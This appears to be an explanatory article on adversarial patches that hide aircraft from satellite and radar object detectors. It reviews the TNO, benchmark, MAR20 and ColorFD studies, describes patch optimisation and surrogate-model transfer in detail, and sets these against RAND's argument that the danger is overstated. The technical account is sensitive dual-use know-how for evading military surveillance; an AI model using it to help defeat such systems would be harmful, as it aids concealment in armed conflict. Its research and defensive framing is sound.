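# Hiding aircraft from an AI surveillance model by changing what it sees, when its server is secure

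## The scenario: what a secure server protects and what it does not

Armies, intelligence agencies and commercial firms photograph airfields from satellites, drones and aeroplanes, and they collect more pictures than people can look through. Some therefore run the pictures through an object detector first, a machine-learning model that draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class, such as "aircraft" or "ship", and a confidence score. Analysts then start with the places the detector marked.

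An evasion attack changes a trained model's input to cause a wrong output. On an airfield, the wrong output of interest is a false negative, where the detector misses an aircraft that is present. An attacker who cannot break into the computer running the detector can still repaint or cover the aircraft, disturb the sensor, or tamper with the image before it reaches that computer. Researchers disagree about how well these methods work. Some have used printed patterns to make detectors miss objects. Others reply that distance, angle and weather spoil such patterns, and that ordinary camouflage deserves more worry.

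### Where such systems are in use

In late February 2026, in the days before the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, a Shanghai company called MizarVision posted satellite pictures of American forces on X. In one post, it counted seven F-22 fighters on the tarmac at Ovda air base in Israel and four more on the runway. According to FlightGlobal, MizarVision owns no satellites and uses artificial intelligence and other remote-sensing tools to scan commercially available images. A group of China-based scholars pointed to American and European suppliers as the source of the images, but the American supplier Vantor told FlightGlobal that it sells no imagery to Chinese entities. Iran later struck some of the sites in the posts, but it is unclear whether it used the pictures.

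Armies buy automated analysis openly. In May 2026 the Finnish-Polish company ICEYE delivered four satellites to Poland that carry synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms images from reflected pulses and works at night and through cloud. Airforce Technology's *ICEYE delivers Poland's radar satellite system in under 12 months* (2026) gives their finest resolution as 25 centimetres. Radar images look little like photographs, and people need training to read them. So on 28 October the Polish army signed a contract worth just over 15 million złoty with SATIM, a company in Kraków whose software detects and classifies aircraft, ships and vehicles in radar images. Spider's Web's *Wojsko będzie widzieć przez chmury* (2026) lists the purchase as a server version of the software, 30 client interfaces, and a simulator that produces radar signatures of military equipment.

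Germany has made a similar purchase. Adamowski (2026), in *Germany, Poland tap SATIM to analyze military satellite imagery*, covers both countries. Anews' *Germany, Poland sign technology deal for advanced military satellite system* (2025) reported that the arms maker Rheinmetall took on SATIM as a supplier for the German armed forces' radar satellite programme. According to Forsal.pl's *Niemiecka armia korzysta z polsko-fińskich satelitów ICEYE*, that programme is worth €1.7 billion and includes both supplying images and analysing them with AI. Such announcements show that the systems exist and that governments pay for them, but they are poor evidence of how often the software misses an aircraft.

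### One image, from the apron to the analyst

An image goes through eight steps before anyone acts on it. The secured server holds three of them.

| Step | What happens | Inside the secured server? |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Aircraft, concrete, shadows and covers reflect sunlight or radar pulses | No |
| Sensor | A camera or radar records whatever reaches it | No |
| Downlink | The satellite transmits its data to a ground station | No |
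| Supplier | Software on the ground forms the picture, corrects it, ties it to map coordinates and sends it on | No |
| Preprocessing | The server cuts, resizes or brightens the picture to fit the detector | Yes |
| Detector | The model turns pixels into boxes and scores | Yes |
| Alert | A rule turns the boxes into a message or a report | Yes |
| Analyst | A person opens the message and judges it against other information | No |

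In the Polish case, a different organisation is responsible for almost every line of that table. ICEYE built the satellites. Wojskowe Zakłady Łączności Nr 1, part of the state arms group PGZ, supplied the ground infrastructure. A defence ministry agency called ARGUS operates the system, and SATIM writes the detector. SATIM gives an example of a secured server in *Tysiące zdjęć, bardzo krótki czas na decyzję*, a Rzeczpospolita article for which it supplied the text. It says its models can run entirely within the customer's own infrastructure, and no data need leave it. A firm in MizarVision's position depends on a looser arrangement, because others own all the satellites it uses.

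The last two lines of the table affect what happens when the model misses an aircraft. SATIM (2026) advertises machine-readable output and automated alerts for customers whose satellites can produce hundreds of images a day. An analyst who works from alerts looks closely at the places with boxes and little or not at all at the rest. Such an analyst loses about a minute to a false alarm but gets no sign that the model has missed an aircraft.

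### What the server's security stops

A well-defended server prevents attackers from copying the model's weights, the numbers set by training. An attacker with a copy could calculate on their own computer how any change to an image would affect the model's score. Server security also protects images that have already arrived. An intruder who could reach them could edit the aircraft out or delete the alert, without having to design a pattern that fools the model.

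It also blocks unauthorised queries. Someone who can submit pictures and read the answers can search for a working change by trial and error. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, reports that recent techniques against image classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Because of this risk, *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends limiting access to the model and logging what users submit to it. Logging is useful even on a closed network, since an insider could watch the scores at any of thirty client interfaces.

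None of these protections checks what a picture shows if it arrives by the normal route. If an attacker changes how an aircraft on the apron looks, the file that reaches the server is still a faithful record of the scene, the model is the one the army bought, and the user has permission, but the aircraft gets a low score. No intrusion alarm goes off because nobody has broken into the server. The NCSC's guide treats the model as one component among many. It advises designers to plan for a sudden rise in the model's error rate and warns that they cannot rely on the model itself to reveal one.

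Securing one customer's server also does not protect knowledge of the model held elsewhere. SATIM names the German armed forces, those of the United Arab Emirates, Japan's defence ministry and an American intelligence agency among the users of its software. It is not public how similar their copies are, but software with several buyers can leak from any of them.

An attacker can exploit preprocessing from outside, even though the code runs inside the secure server. F-Secure's *Threat modelling geospatial machine learning systems*, based on a 2021 study, uses the example of a system that counts cars in satellite images of a car park. The system shrank each image from 2048 by 1294 pixels to 256 by 162 before detection, so each pixel in the smaller image represented about 64 in the original. Many resizing methods do not weight those 64 pixels equally. F-Secure's researchers altered only the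 few pixels that affected the result, so that a car park that looked full to a person viewing the original image appeared half empty after shrinking. The attacker must know or guess the resizing method and final size, and be able to edit the image before it reaches the server. A system that cuts a large scene into full-resolution tiles without shrinking them is not vulnerable to this attack.

### Three places where the input can change

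The attacker can change the **scene** before the sensor records it, which is called a physical attack. Examples include paint, covers, decoys, printed patterns and parking the aircraft under a roof. A physical attack requires no access to any computer, only to the aircraft or the ground around it, which the aircraft's owner already has. But the attacker loses control over the result, because the sun, the angle of view, haze and the sensor's blur all alter the pattern before the model receives it.

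They can also interfere with the **sensor's reception** by sending light or radio energy towards the instrument so that it records something other than the scene. In *Radaraufnahmen vom Feind* (inSüdthüringen), an expert named Süß lists signal interference and cyberattacks among the ways to attack radar satellites. Interference is neither clearly "physical" nor clearly "digital", since nobody alters the aircraft or edits a file. Crude jamming tends to leave bright streaks or a spoiled patch across the image. That can hide an airfield for one satellite pass, but the patch draws attention. Using interference to remove a single aircraft from an otherwise clean image is much harder.

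The remaining point of attack is the **image feed before delivery**, which includes the ground station, the supplier's storage and the transfer to the customer. Editing an image's pixels is a digital attack, and it gives the attacker much finer control than painting an aircraft. It also requires a break-in, or a dishonest employee, at some organisation in the chain. Whether this counts as defeating a "secure server" depends on which systems are considered part of the server, but a buyer who has secured only their own machines is still exposed. Digital signatures on images address part of this exposure.

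Much of the research on hiding objects from detectors involves editing image files, because that is easy to do and repeat. The results apply to an attacker who can alter the feed. They apply to an attacker on the apron only if the same pattern still works after someone has made it, laid it out and photographed it from above.

### How an aircraft drops out of the output

A detector receives an image as a grid of numbers. Each pixel of a colour photograph has three brightness values, and each pixel of a radar image usually has one, for the strength of the echo. Layers of learned filters turn this grid into maps of features. The early layers respond to edges and corners, and the later ones to larger arrangements such as a wing joined to a fuselage. From these maps the network computes candidate boxes at many positions. Each box has four numbers for its place and size, and a score between 0 and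 1 for each class. Most candidates lie on bare ground and score close to zero. One aircraft usually produces several overlapping candidates, and in most designs a clean-up step keeps the best one and drops its near-duplicates. The software also discards every box that scores below the confidence threshold, which the operator chooses.

A score reflects how closely the pixels in a box resemble what training rewarded, so a value of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten such boxes contain an aircraft. An attacker can therefore hope to lower the score by changing the pixels. However, they have to lower it for every overlapping candidate box, because the model still reports the aircraft if even one score stays above the threshold. Vassilev and colleagues give this as the reason object detectors are harder to evade than classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image.

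An example with invented scores shows the effect. The detector proposes boxes on four aircraft parked on an apron, A to D, and on a fuel truck and a painted marking. The score threshold is 0.50. The attacker changes the appearance of aircraft B only.

| Candidate | What is there | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Aircraft | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| B | Aircraft | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| C | Aircraft | 0.71 | 0.71 |
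| D | Aircraft, half in shadow | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| E | Fuel truck | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| F | Painted marking | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The attack removes B from the output, leaving A, C and the fuel truck. B has no row, not even one labelled as a building or flagged as doubtful, so an alert rule that counts aircraft receives three instead of four. Lowering B's score to 0.49 would have been enough to remove it.

Aircraft D was missing from the output from the start, without any attack. Its absence looks identical to that of an aircraft hidden by an attack. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* identifies this ambiguity between ordinary malfunction and deliberate attack as a source of miscalculation between states. The same ambiguity makes it harder to investigate why an aircraft was missed.

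The operator could lower the threshold to 0.40. The model would then report B and D again, but it would also report the painted marking. One false detection is acceptable on a single apron. Across hundreds of images a day, most of them showing empty ground, a low threshold can fill the queue with markings and trucks, and reviewing them can use up the time the army bought the software to save.

### Precision, recall and average precision

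Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. With TP for correct detections, FP for false alarms and FN for false negatives:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is usually measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common threshold is 0.5. On the invented apron, precision and recall are both 3/4 before the attack. After it, precision falls to 2/3 and recall to 2/4.

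Both figures depend on the threshold, so researchers often report average precision (AP), which summarizes performance over all thresholds as a number from 0 to 100%. They sort every candidate by score, go down the list and note the precision so far at each real aircraft, then average those values over all the aircraft present. Before the attack, the order is A, B, C, fuel truck, D, marking, and the values are 1, 1, 1 and 4/5, which gives an AP of 95%. After the attack, B is at the bottom of the list, and the values are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/6, which gives an AP of about 85%. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes.

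So AP loses ten points while one aircraft in four disappears from view. If the attack had been stronger and left no candidate on B, AP would drop to 69%, but the analyst would still have the same list of A, C and a fuel truck. A published fall in AP therefore measures damage to the whole ranking, and it can be large or small for the same operational result. Finding out whether an aircraft vanished requires the recall at the threshold the operator uses.

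### Evasion, poisoning and model theft

People often confuse attacks on machine learning that call for different defences. Vassilev and colleagues classify these attacks by the stage at which the attacker acts, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. Evasion takes place once the model is in use. The attacker controls the testing data, which is their term for the inputs the model works on after training, and aims for an integrity violation, meaning a wrong prediction that suits the attacker. They class SAR as image data, so the same terms apply to radar images and photographs.

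Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or alters training examples, or tampers with the model's parameters before the buyer installs it. The damage shows up later. F-Secure points out that the resizing trick from the car park can also poison training data, because people label the full-size pictures but the model trains on shrunken versions that no longer match the labels. Model theft takes information out without changing the model. NIST calls learning a model's details through queries "model extraction", and its taxonomy classifies it under privacy.

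A backdoor combines poisoning with a change to the input. The attacker trains the model to misbehave whenever a certain mark appears, then displays that mark. If the model misses an aircraft with a sign painted on it, the cause could be evasion or a backdoor, and the image alone would not show which. The two need different remedies, because retraining on clean data removes a backdoor but does not by itself remove the weakness that evasion exploits.

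Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems* summarises a framework the NCSC published in 2026, which distinguishes seven classes of attack. An attacker can study how a model works, use it to recover information about its training data, poison that data, train the model maliciously, tamper with the finished model's files, attack the hardware, or manipulate the model's input. The NCSC maps these classes against eight goals. The airfield case is model input manipulation, and "evading detection" is one of the goals. The NCSC regards standard cybersecurity as the foundation, but finds that weaknesses specific to machine learning often need their own defences, which are not yet mature or widely deployed. NIST similarly leaves attacks on the platform that hosts a model to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies.

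Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows its weights and design, a black-box attacker knows neither, and NIST's taxonomy places a range of grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the design but not the weights. Researchers study white-box attacks largely to find the worst case. They often call black-box attacks the realistic ones, but the black-box attacker in that literature can usually send the model pictures and read its outputs. A secure server prevents this too. Anyone who wants to compute a pattern must then use a surrogate model, which they have trained or obtained to stand in for the real one, and rely on transfer, meaning that an attack computed against one model also works on another.

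## The case that a small pattern can hide an aircraft

Camouflage nets and paint are meant to fool human eyes, and they often work badly on something as large as a transport plane. Crews need time to spread a net, and the aircraft's outline tends to show through it. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) starts from this problem. Most of the researchers work at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, and two work at the Dutch defence ministry. They argue that if software picks out the images that people look at, the aircraft's owner only has to defeat the software.

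In the drone surveillance they describe, an operator confirms or rejects each box that the detector draws, which they expect to cut manual inspection by several orders of magnitude. But if the detector misses an aircraft, it draws no box for the operator to check. If the software sends the operator one picture in a thousand, nobody looks at the other 999, including the one with the missed aircraft.

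On this view, it hardly matters that the pattern is conspicuous, because nobody opens the picture. Anyone who did would see a garish square on a grey aircraft and would probably want to know why it was there.

The argument is stronger the more analysts rely on the marks. The Debrief's *Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning for Remote Sensing Expose AI's "Blind Spot"* describes models that now sift sensor data only trained analysts used to handle, and SATIM's automated alerts fit that description. An analyst who counts the aircraft at one known airfield by eye every morning will notice the square. The argument is most convincing when analysts are searching a whole coastline for aircraft in unexpected places, because nobody has time to check the unmarked pictures.

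### From invisible changes to a printed square

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too slight for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel an image. They computed each change for one image and applied it to the file. This method is little help to someone on an airfield apron, who cannot access the file or know in advance which picture the satellite will take.

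Later researchers changed the object itself instead of the image file. In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition. They computed the pattern from a large set of photographs rather than one, and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. In 2017 Anish Athalye and colleagues optimised the surface of a 3D-printed object over many simulated poses and lighting conditions. This technique is called expectation over transformation, and most work on physical attacks still uses some form of it.

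In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues computed an adversarial patch, a pattern that makes a model err whenever it appears in the image, and did not try to hide it. When they put a printed sticker of the pattern on a table, an image classifier labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. The same sticker worked in any scene because, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, the optimiser selects one pattern that succeeds on average over many images, positions and transformations. Brown and colleagues also warned that attackers could share such a pattern online for others to print.

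Detectors were harder to fool, because the score of every box on an object has to drop below the threshold. In 2018 Xin Liu and colleagues disabled two well-known detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, with a pattern in the corner of the image. But Adhikari and colleagues point out that Liu's group edited the image file, and that some of their pixel values could fall outside the range an image can hold. Other groups used patterns in the real world to attack the detection of stop signs, which all look much the same.

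People vary far more than stop signs do. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, computed a square about 40 centimetres wide that a person holds in front of the body. Their target was YOLOv2, a detector that finds and labels everything in an image in one pass. On a standard set of pedestrian photographs, they compared the detector's output with and without the square, at a confidence threshold of 0.4:

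| Square on the person | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87% |
| Computed pattern, best version | 26% |

The first row is 100% because the researchers took the detector's output on the clean photographs as the correct answer. The noise row shows the effect of covering part of the person with any square of that size. That covering accounts for 13 of the 74 points the detector lost, and the pattern accounts for the rest.

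Thys and colleagues got these figures by inserting the squares into the photographs digitally. They also filmed people holding a printed square and found that it generally worked if held in the right position, but they give no success rate for it.

### How researchers compute the pattern

The aircraft studies took over this method with few changes. It starts from a random square and adjusts the pixels step by step to make one quantity as small as possible:

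average of L_obj over many images and random changes + α · L_nps + β · L_tv

The first term measures how well the model still detects the objects. The other two are penalties, weighted by α and β, that keep the pattern printable and smooth.

**L_obj** is the highest object score in the image. YOLOv2 gives each candidate box an object score, for how likely the box is to contain any object, and separate scores for each class. The method lowers the highest score because the detector needs only one high-scoring box to report the object. Suppose the detector proposes three overlapping boxes on one aircraft, with scores of 0.88, 0.84 and 0.79. If a pattern cuts only the first to 0.30, the detector still reports the aircraft at 0.84. The optimiser then lowers the second score, then the third, and continues until no box has a high score.

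Thys and colleagues also tried lowering the class score, but recall fell only to 78%. The detector tended to swap one class for another. When they lowered both scores together, one pattern came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector reported it as one. On an airfield, the analyst would still see a box around a mislabelled aircraft.

**L_nps**, the non-printability score, measures how far the colour of each pixel in the pattern is from the nearest colour a printer can produce. A printer replaces any colour it cannot mix with one it can, so without this penalty the printed pattern could differ from the one that worked on the screen.

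**L_tv**, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Without this penalty, an optimiser tends to produce something close to noise, with sharp jumps between pixels that cameras capture badly. Three neighbouring pixels with brightness 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 add 0.2 to the penalty, while 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 add 1.6. A slight blur flattens the second group but leaves the first almost unchanged.

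The averaging makes the pattern robust, but only to the kinds of change that the software simulates. In every round the software pastes the current pattern onto the objects in a batch of photographs, randomly rotating and resizing it, adding noise, and shifting its brightness and contrast. A pattern that works from only one angle will do badly on average, so the optimiser moves away from it. Thys and colleagues rotated their pattern only a little, because people hold a sign more or less upright. Aircraft seen from above can point in any direction, so Adhikari and colleagues rotated theirs through the full circle, and most of their finished patterns look roughly the same whichever way they are turned.

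The software adjusts the pattern using the same calculation that normally trains the model. The calculation works backwards through the network's layers to find how a small change in each weight or pixel would affect the score. Ordinary training uses the result to update the weights, but here the software updates only the pattern's pixels and keeps the weights fixed. An attacker who cannot reach the server cannot change the detector, so the pattern has to work against the detector as it is. If the software could also change the weights, it could lower the score just by ruining its own copy of the detector, while the copy on the server would still find aircraft.

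The calculation does need a copy of the weights, so an attacker in this scenario would have to run it on a surrogate model.

### The TNO study

Adhikari and colleagues applied the method to aircraft, using pictures from DOTA, a public collection of about 2,800 large images from Google Earth and specific satellites. They cut these into smaller squares and kept those that contained aeroplanes, using 2,200 to compute the patterns and 850 to test them. The detector was a version of YOLOv2 that others had already trained on DOTA.

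They tried five configurations: a large patch on the aircraft, a small one on the aircraft, a large one next to it, a small one in duller colours, and two even smaller ones together. As a control for each, they used a patch of random noise of the same size in the same place. They compare the noise patch to a camouflage net because it only hides what is under it.

The large patch was a fifth of the width and height of the aircraft's bounding box and covered 4% of its area. The small patch was a tenth of the width and height and covered 1%. Each patch covered a somewhat larger share of the aircraft itself, because an aircraft does not fill its box.

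| Configuration | Area relative to the box | AP with noise | AP with computed pattern | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 4% | 52.3% | 5.6% | 46.7 points |
| Small, on the aircraft | 1% | 94.0% | 37.8% | 56.2 points |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 4% | 99.0% | 83.3% | 15.7 points |

The large patch had the strongest effect. With the threshold set so that four in five reported boxes were correct, the detector found none of the aircraft. But a good part of that effect did not come from the pattern, since plain noise of the same size alone cut AP to 52.3%.

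The small patch is better evidence that a small pattern can hide an aircraft. Noise covering 1% of the box lowered the detector's score by only six points, and the computed pattern lowered it by another 56. Covering part of the aircraft cannot explain a gap of that size.

The patch beside the aircraft was much less effective, and so was the one in duller colours, which the researchers had included because a person or an automatic check would find it harder to spot. In this study, the pattern had to be conspicuous to work well, which is a disadvantage only if someone looks at the images. Two smaller patches together were no better than one small patch. The researchers also tested the pattern they had computed for the large size at the small size. It still lowered AP by 23.6 points compared with noise, about half the reduction at the large size.

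In one example from the study, lowering the detection threshold from 0.4 to 0.2, a remedy that an operator might try first, would not have recovered any of the hidden jets. In a picture of parked fighters with noise patches, the jets that the detector reported scored between 0.45 and 0.78. With the computed patterns, the same jets scored between 0.01 and 0.04, except for one at 0.14.

The researchers acknowledge three limits to their study. One is that they inserted every patch digitally and did not put a printed pattern on an aircraft. They expected a printed one to have a similar effect, because the random changes imitate real recording conditions and because printed patterns had worked on people. That is reasonable, but the people in those tests stood in front of an ordinary video camera, while a satellite is hundreds of kilometres away.

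They also tested one detector, and they computed the patterns against that same detector. In effect, the attacker had a copy of the model.

The last limit is that, like Thys and colleagues, they took the detector's output on the clean pictures as the truth. On the invented apron of the previous section, that method would leave out aircraft D, which the detector missed from the start, and would count the fuel truck as an aircraft. So the percentages measure what the pattern did to boxes the detector had already drawn, not what share of the aircraft in the pictures the detector would have found.

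### Ten detectors instead of one

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) addressed the second of these limits. They computed patterns against ten detectors: YOLOv2, YOLOv3, five sizes of YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN, SSD, and one built on the Swin Transformer, a newer type of network. They trained the detectors on DOTA and computed the patterns on RSOD, another public set of satellite pictures.

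Lian and colleagues also changed the first term of the objective. They replaced the highest score in each image, which Thys used, with the mean score of all the objects still detected. Each step therefore uses every detected object instead of a single box, which usually made the pattern stronger. Against Faster R-CNN, for instance, AP fell to 32.9%, compared with 46.9% with Thys's version. Thys's version did better against the smallest YOLOv5.

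The table gives AP when the attacker computed the pattern against the same detector, again with the detector's clean output counted as 100%.

| Detector | Noise on the aircraft | Pattern on the aircraft | Pattern beside the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2% | 6.3% | 20.7% |
| YOLOv3 | 95.1% | 59.2% | 64.5% |
| YOLOv5n (smallest) | 94.9% | 83.9% | 39.4% |
| YOLOv5s | 95.2% | 63.6% | 60.7% |
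| YOLOv5m | 96.4% | 73.5% | 55.2% |
| YOLOv5l | 96.7% | 72.1% | 54.2% |
| YOLOv5x (largest) | 96.6% | 73.9% | 62.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4% | 32.9% | 30.3% |
| SSD | 75.7% | 25.1% | 44.6% |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1% | 73.6% | 57.9% |

The largest AP drop given in the paper's summary, 87.86%, is the difference between the first two numbers in the YOLOv2 row. No other detector in the table had a drop nearly as large. For the five sizes of YOLOv5, a pattern on the aircraft lowered AP by between 11 and 32 points. TNO also used YOLOv2, the weakest of the ten detectors, so its result is not typical. Still, a 25-point drop can mean that more than a quarter of the aircraft are hidden. On the invented apron, AP fell by only ten points when one aircraft in four disappeared.

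The last column contradicts the TNO study, where a patch beside the aircraft did little. Here, it did more damage than a patch on the aircraft for seven of the ten detectors. A detector learns from an aircraft's surroundings as well as its shape, so changing the surroundings can plausibly lower the score. *CBA* (2023) builds an attack on this idea by altering only the background around the aircraft. A later study led by Shaohui Mei, covered in The Debrief's article, also found that altering the background did more harm than altering the object. However, Mei also co-wrote the 2022 benchmark, so this is not independent confirmation.

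Lian and colleagues did more physical testing of the patterns than TNO, but it was limited. In one test they photographed the patterns and pasted the photographs onto aircraft in a satellite picture from a public dataset. The detector missed some of the aircraft entirely. This shows that the patterns can still work after being photographed, but the aircraft, lighting and overhead view all came from an existing picture. In another test they photographed model aircraft from several angles and distances, and they report that the patterns hid most of them. They show example pictures of these results but give no success rates.

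### The strongest results since 2025

More recent studies count how many aircraft disappear, which is closer to what an analyst would want to know. The highest figures come from *Spatially Adaptive and Distillation-Enhanced Mini-Patch Attacks for Remote Sensing Image Object Detection* (2025), from a research academy of the China Electronics Technology Group. Its main test set was MAR20, a collection of 3,842 Google Earth images of 60 military airports, with labels for more than 22,000 aircraft of 20 military types. The researchers used several small patches per aircraft instead of one large one, together covering 9% of the aircraft's bounding box. At a threshold of 0.4, YOLOv3 missed 98.9% of the aircraft and the newer YOLOv8 missed 85.3%. By the study's definition, these shares include any aircraft the detector would have missed without a patch.

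For comparison, the researchers ran Thys's 2019 method, which was designed to hide pedestrians, over the same total area. YOLOv3 missed 91.6% of the military aircraft, and YOLOv8, a much later detector, missed 68.2%. *The Vanishing Truth Patch* (2026) also reports a high success rate on MAR20 against YOLOv3 and two sizes of YOLOv5.

YOLOv8 missed 85% of the aircraft at the chosen threshold, but its mAP under attack was still 40%. Average precision cannot be higher than the largest share of aircraft that the detector finds at any threshold, so YOLOv8 would have found at least roughly 40% of them at a much lower threshold. Many of the missed aircraft were still detected, but with scores below the chosen threshold. This is a milder failure than the one in TNO's picture of the fighters, although an operator who lowered the threshold that far would get more false alarms.

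The most carefully controlled result is from August 2026. Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ColorFD*, tested 407 aircraft in 100 images. They dropped the computed texture and used a few small squares of plain colour. Their percentages translate into these counts:

| Aircraft missed, out of 407 | YOLOv5u | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 6 | 16 |
| Squares of random noise | 12 | 46 |
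| Coloured squares, best version | 324 | 387 |

Random squares hid six more aircraft than YOLOv5u missed anyway, and the optimised ones hid more than 300, which leaves little doubt that the optimisation matters. Plain colours are also easy to print, so one of the usual objections to computed textures doesn't apply. Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) had found, in *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Vehicle Detection in Synthetic Overhead Imagery*, that limiting the colours and adding other practical restrictions made attacks on vehicle detectors less successful. Guo's result suggests that such restrictions need not weaken an attack very much.

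The method does not need the detector's weights, but its trial-and-error search needs a great many of the detector's outputs, so here too the attacker would have to use a surrogate model.

Guo and colleagues then cut squares from coloured paper and stuck them on four metal model aircraft, which they photographed with a fixed camera from a fixed angle. The squares did not quite match the computed colours and sat slightly out of place on the curved surfaces, but YOLOv5u still missed all four models. The experiments in *Dual Ensemble Enhanced Physical Attacks on Aerial Detection* (2025) were also done at reduced scale, and the best-known outdoor tests from the air were done on cars. In 2020 Adhikari and colleagues listed a trial with printed patterns on real aeroplanes as future work, and none of the aircraft studies described here has carried one out.

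## The case that the danger is overstated and ordinary camouflage matters more

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American policy institute, argue in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic papers imply. They accept that a pattern can fool a detector, but doubt that an enemy would find such an attack worth the trouble. They reproduced many published attacks but failed to reproduce some others, and suspect that the papers showed only their best examples. They last checked their references in October 2022, before the strongest results against aircraft appeared.

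### RAND's scenario

In the study's scenario, an army called Red is trying to hide a valuable asset from the American side, Blue. Blue searches for it with cameras, SAR and signals intelligence, which here means intercepted voice communications. Blue collects far more data than its people can examine, so models search each feed and another system combines their results. People check only the positive detections.

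Red can hide the asset or use decoys to overwhelm Blue's staff with false alarms. Zhang and colleagues study only hiding, citing limited time and money and their sponsor's preference.

The scenario has the same weak point as the apron with the alert rule, but it is more favorable to the defender because Blue has two other sensors to rely on if a pattern fools the camera's model, while a firm that buys only photographs has none.

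### Why a physical attack, and why a crude one

To edit the pixels of an image, Red must first break into Blue's network. Once inside, it could quietly alter data for months or launch a more destructive attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore set digital attacks aside and assume that Red has to change the object itself.

This reasoning works for Blue's own network but is weaker for a commercial supplier's. An intruder in a satellite company's storage cannot delete Blue's alerts or shut down its server, so changing the images may be the worst they can do to Blue. The study does not assess tampering along the data supply chain, because it counts this as a digital attack. But such an intruder would hardly need an adversarial pattern. They could paste concrete over the aircraft in the images, which would fool the analyst as well as the model.

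A physical attack brings other difficulties. Red has to learn enough about Blue's model to compute a pattern, then make the pattern large enough for the sensor to resolve. Success also depends on the angle and scale of Blue's image, which Red doesn't control. In RAND's trial with a drone and a Jeep, printed patterns stopped working once the drone was more than about 100 feet up. Having to learn about the model is a weaker obstacle, because attackers who knew nothing about it still did heavy damage in RAND's computer test.

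Finally, Red has easier options. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a transmitter that inserts false echoes into a radar image. If Red can do that, it can deceive both people and software, so it has no reason to use noise that deceives only software.

They directly compare a computed attack with crude ones only once, in a test on sound. They altered voice clips from 100 Mandarin speakers in four ways and measured how often a model correctly identified the speaker.

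| Change to the recording | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Cutting the sampling rate by a tenth was one of the simplest changes and the most damaging. It lowered accuracy sharply, and people could not hear the difference.

The comparison puts the computed noise at a disadvantage, though, because the RAND team tested it on a model that identifies speakers, while its inventors designed it to make transcription software write down the wrong words. The team found that it could succeed every time against transcription software if the attacker had full knowledge of the model and could feed it the file directly. Their report also describes a newer attack on speaker recognition that needs no such knowledge and worked through the air in 70 to 100% of laboratory trials. They concede that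 attacks of this kind could be approaching practical use.

So the table suggests that a model can fail badly after an ordinary change that wasn't designed to fool it, but it is poor evidence that computed attacks are weak. The study has no equivalent test for pictures, such as comparing a printed pattern on the Jeep with a plain tarpaulin.

### The comparison with electronic warfare

Armies have used fragile technology before. In the Second World War, each side built radio and radar equipment, and the other built devices to defeat it. RAND's reading of that history is that success depended on how quickly an army realised the enemy had beaten a piece of equipment, withdrew it and replaced it.

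Zhang and colleagues expect AI to follow the same course. They estimate that Blue would need days to weeks to develop a software patch or a new tactic, hours to send out the software, and weeks to train its people. Once Blue has discovered a pattern, retraining the model to withstand it is often trivial, so Red might get to use the pattern only once.

The RAND team give no figure for the first stage, in which Blue finds out that something is wrong. They call it highly variable and say it depends on luck, how often people make spot checks, and statistical alerts. The comparison with radar is weakest here, because an operator usually notices jamming, while a missed aircraft gives no sign. Red keeps the benefit of the pattern until Blue notices, and if Blue never does, it does not matter how quickly Blue could have retrained the model. The team admit that Blue is at a disadvantage with false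 negatives for this reason, and they recommend that people monitor the models for signs of failure.

### What attackers would choose to do

RAND's doubts draw on an older critique from inside the field, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). Most of the team worked at Google Brain, and Justin Gilmer had co-written the paper on the "toaster" sticker. They reviewed papers that proposed defences against evasion and found that well over fifty assumed much the same attacker, who receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only by a tiny amount.

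They then looked for a real product or service whose attacker would have to work under that restriction, but found no convincing example. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match has to keep the fight watchable but does not mind if viewers notice odd cropping. Someone trying to dodge a traffic camera would rather have mud on the number plate than a subtle pattern, because mud also stops the clerk who reviews the photograph from reading the plate.

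Researchers had shown that stickers on a stop sign could make a model misread it, and suggested that this might cause self-driving cars to crash. In their best-known example, Gilmer and colleagues responded with a photograph of a stop sign lying on the ground. Knocking a sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light, from any angle and at any image size. The nearest equivalent for an aircraft is parking it in a hangar.

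They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model gets the image wrong anyway. The owner of aircraft D on the invented apron carried out this attack without knowing it. Attackers can already exploit any model that makes ordinary errors.
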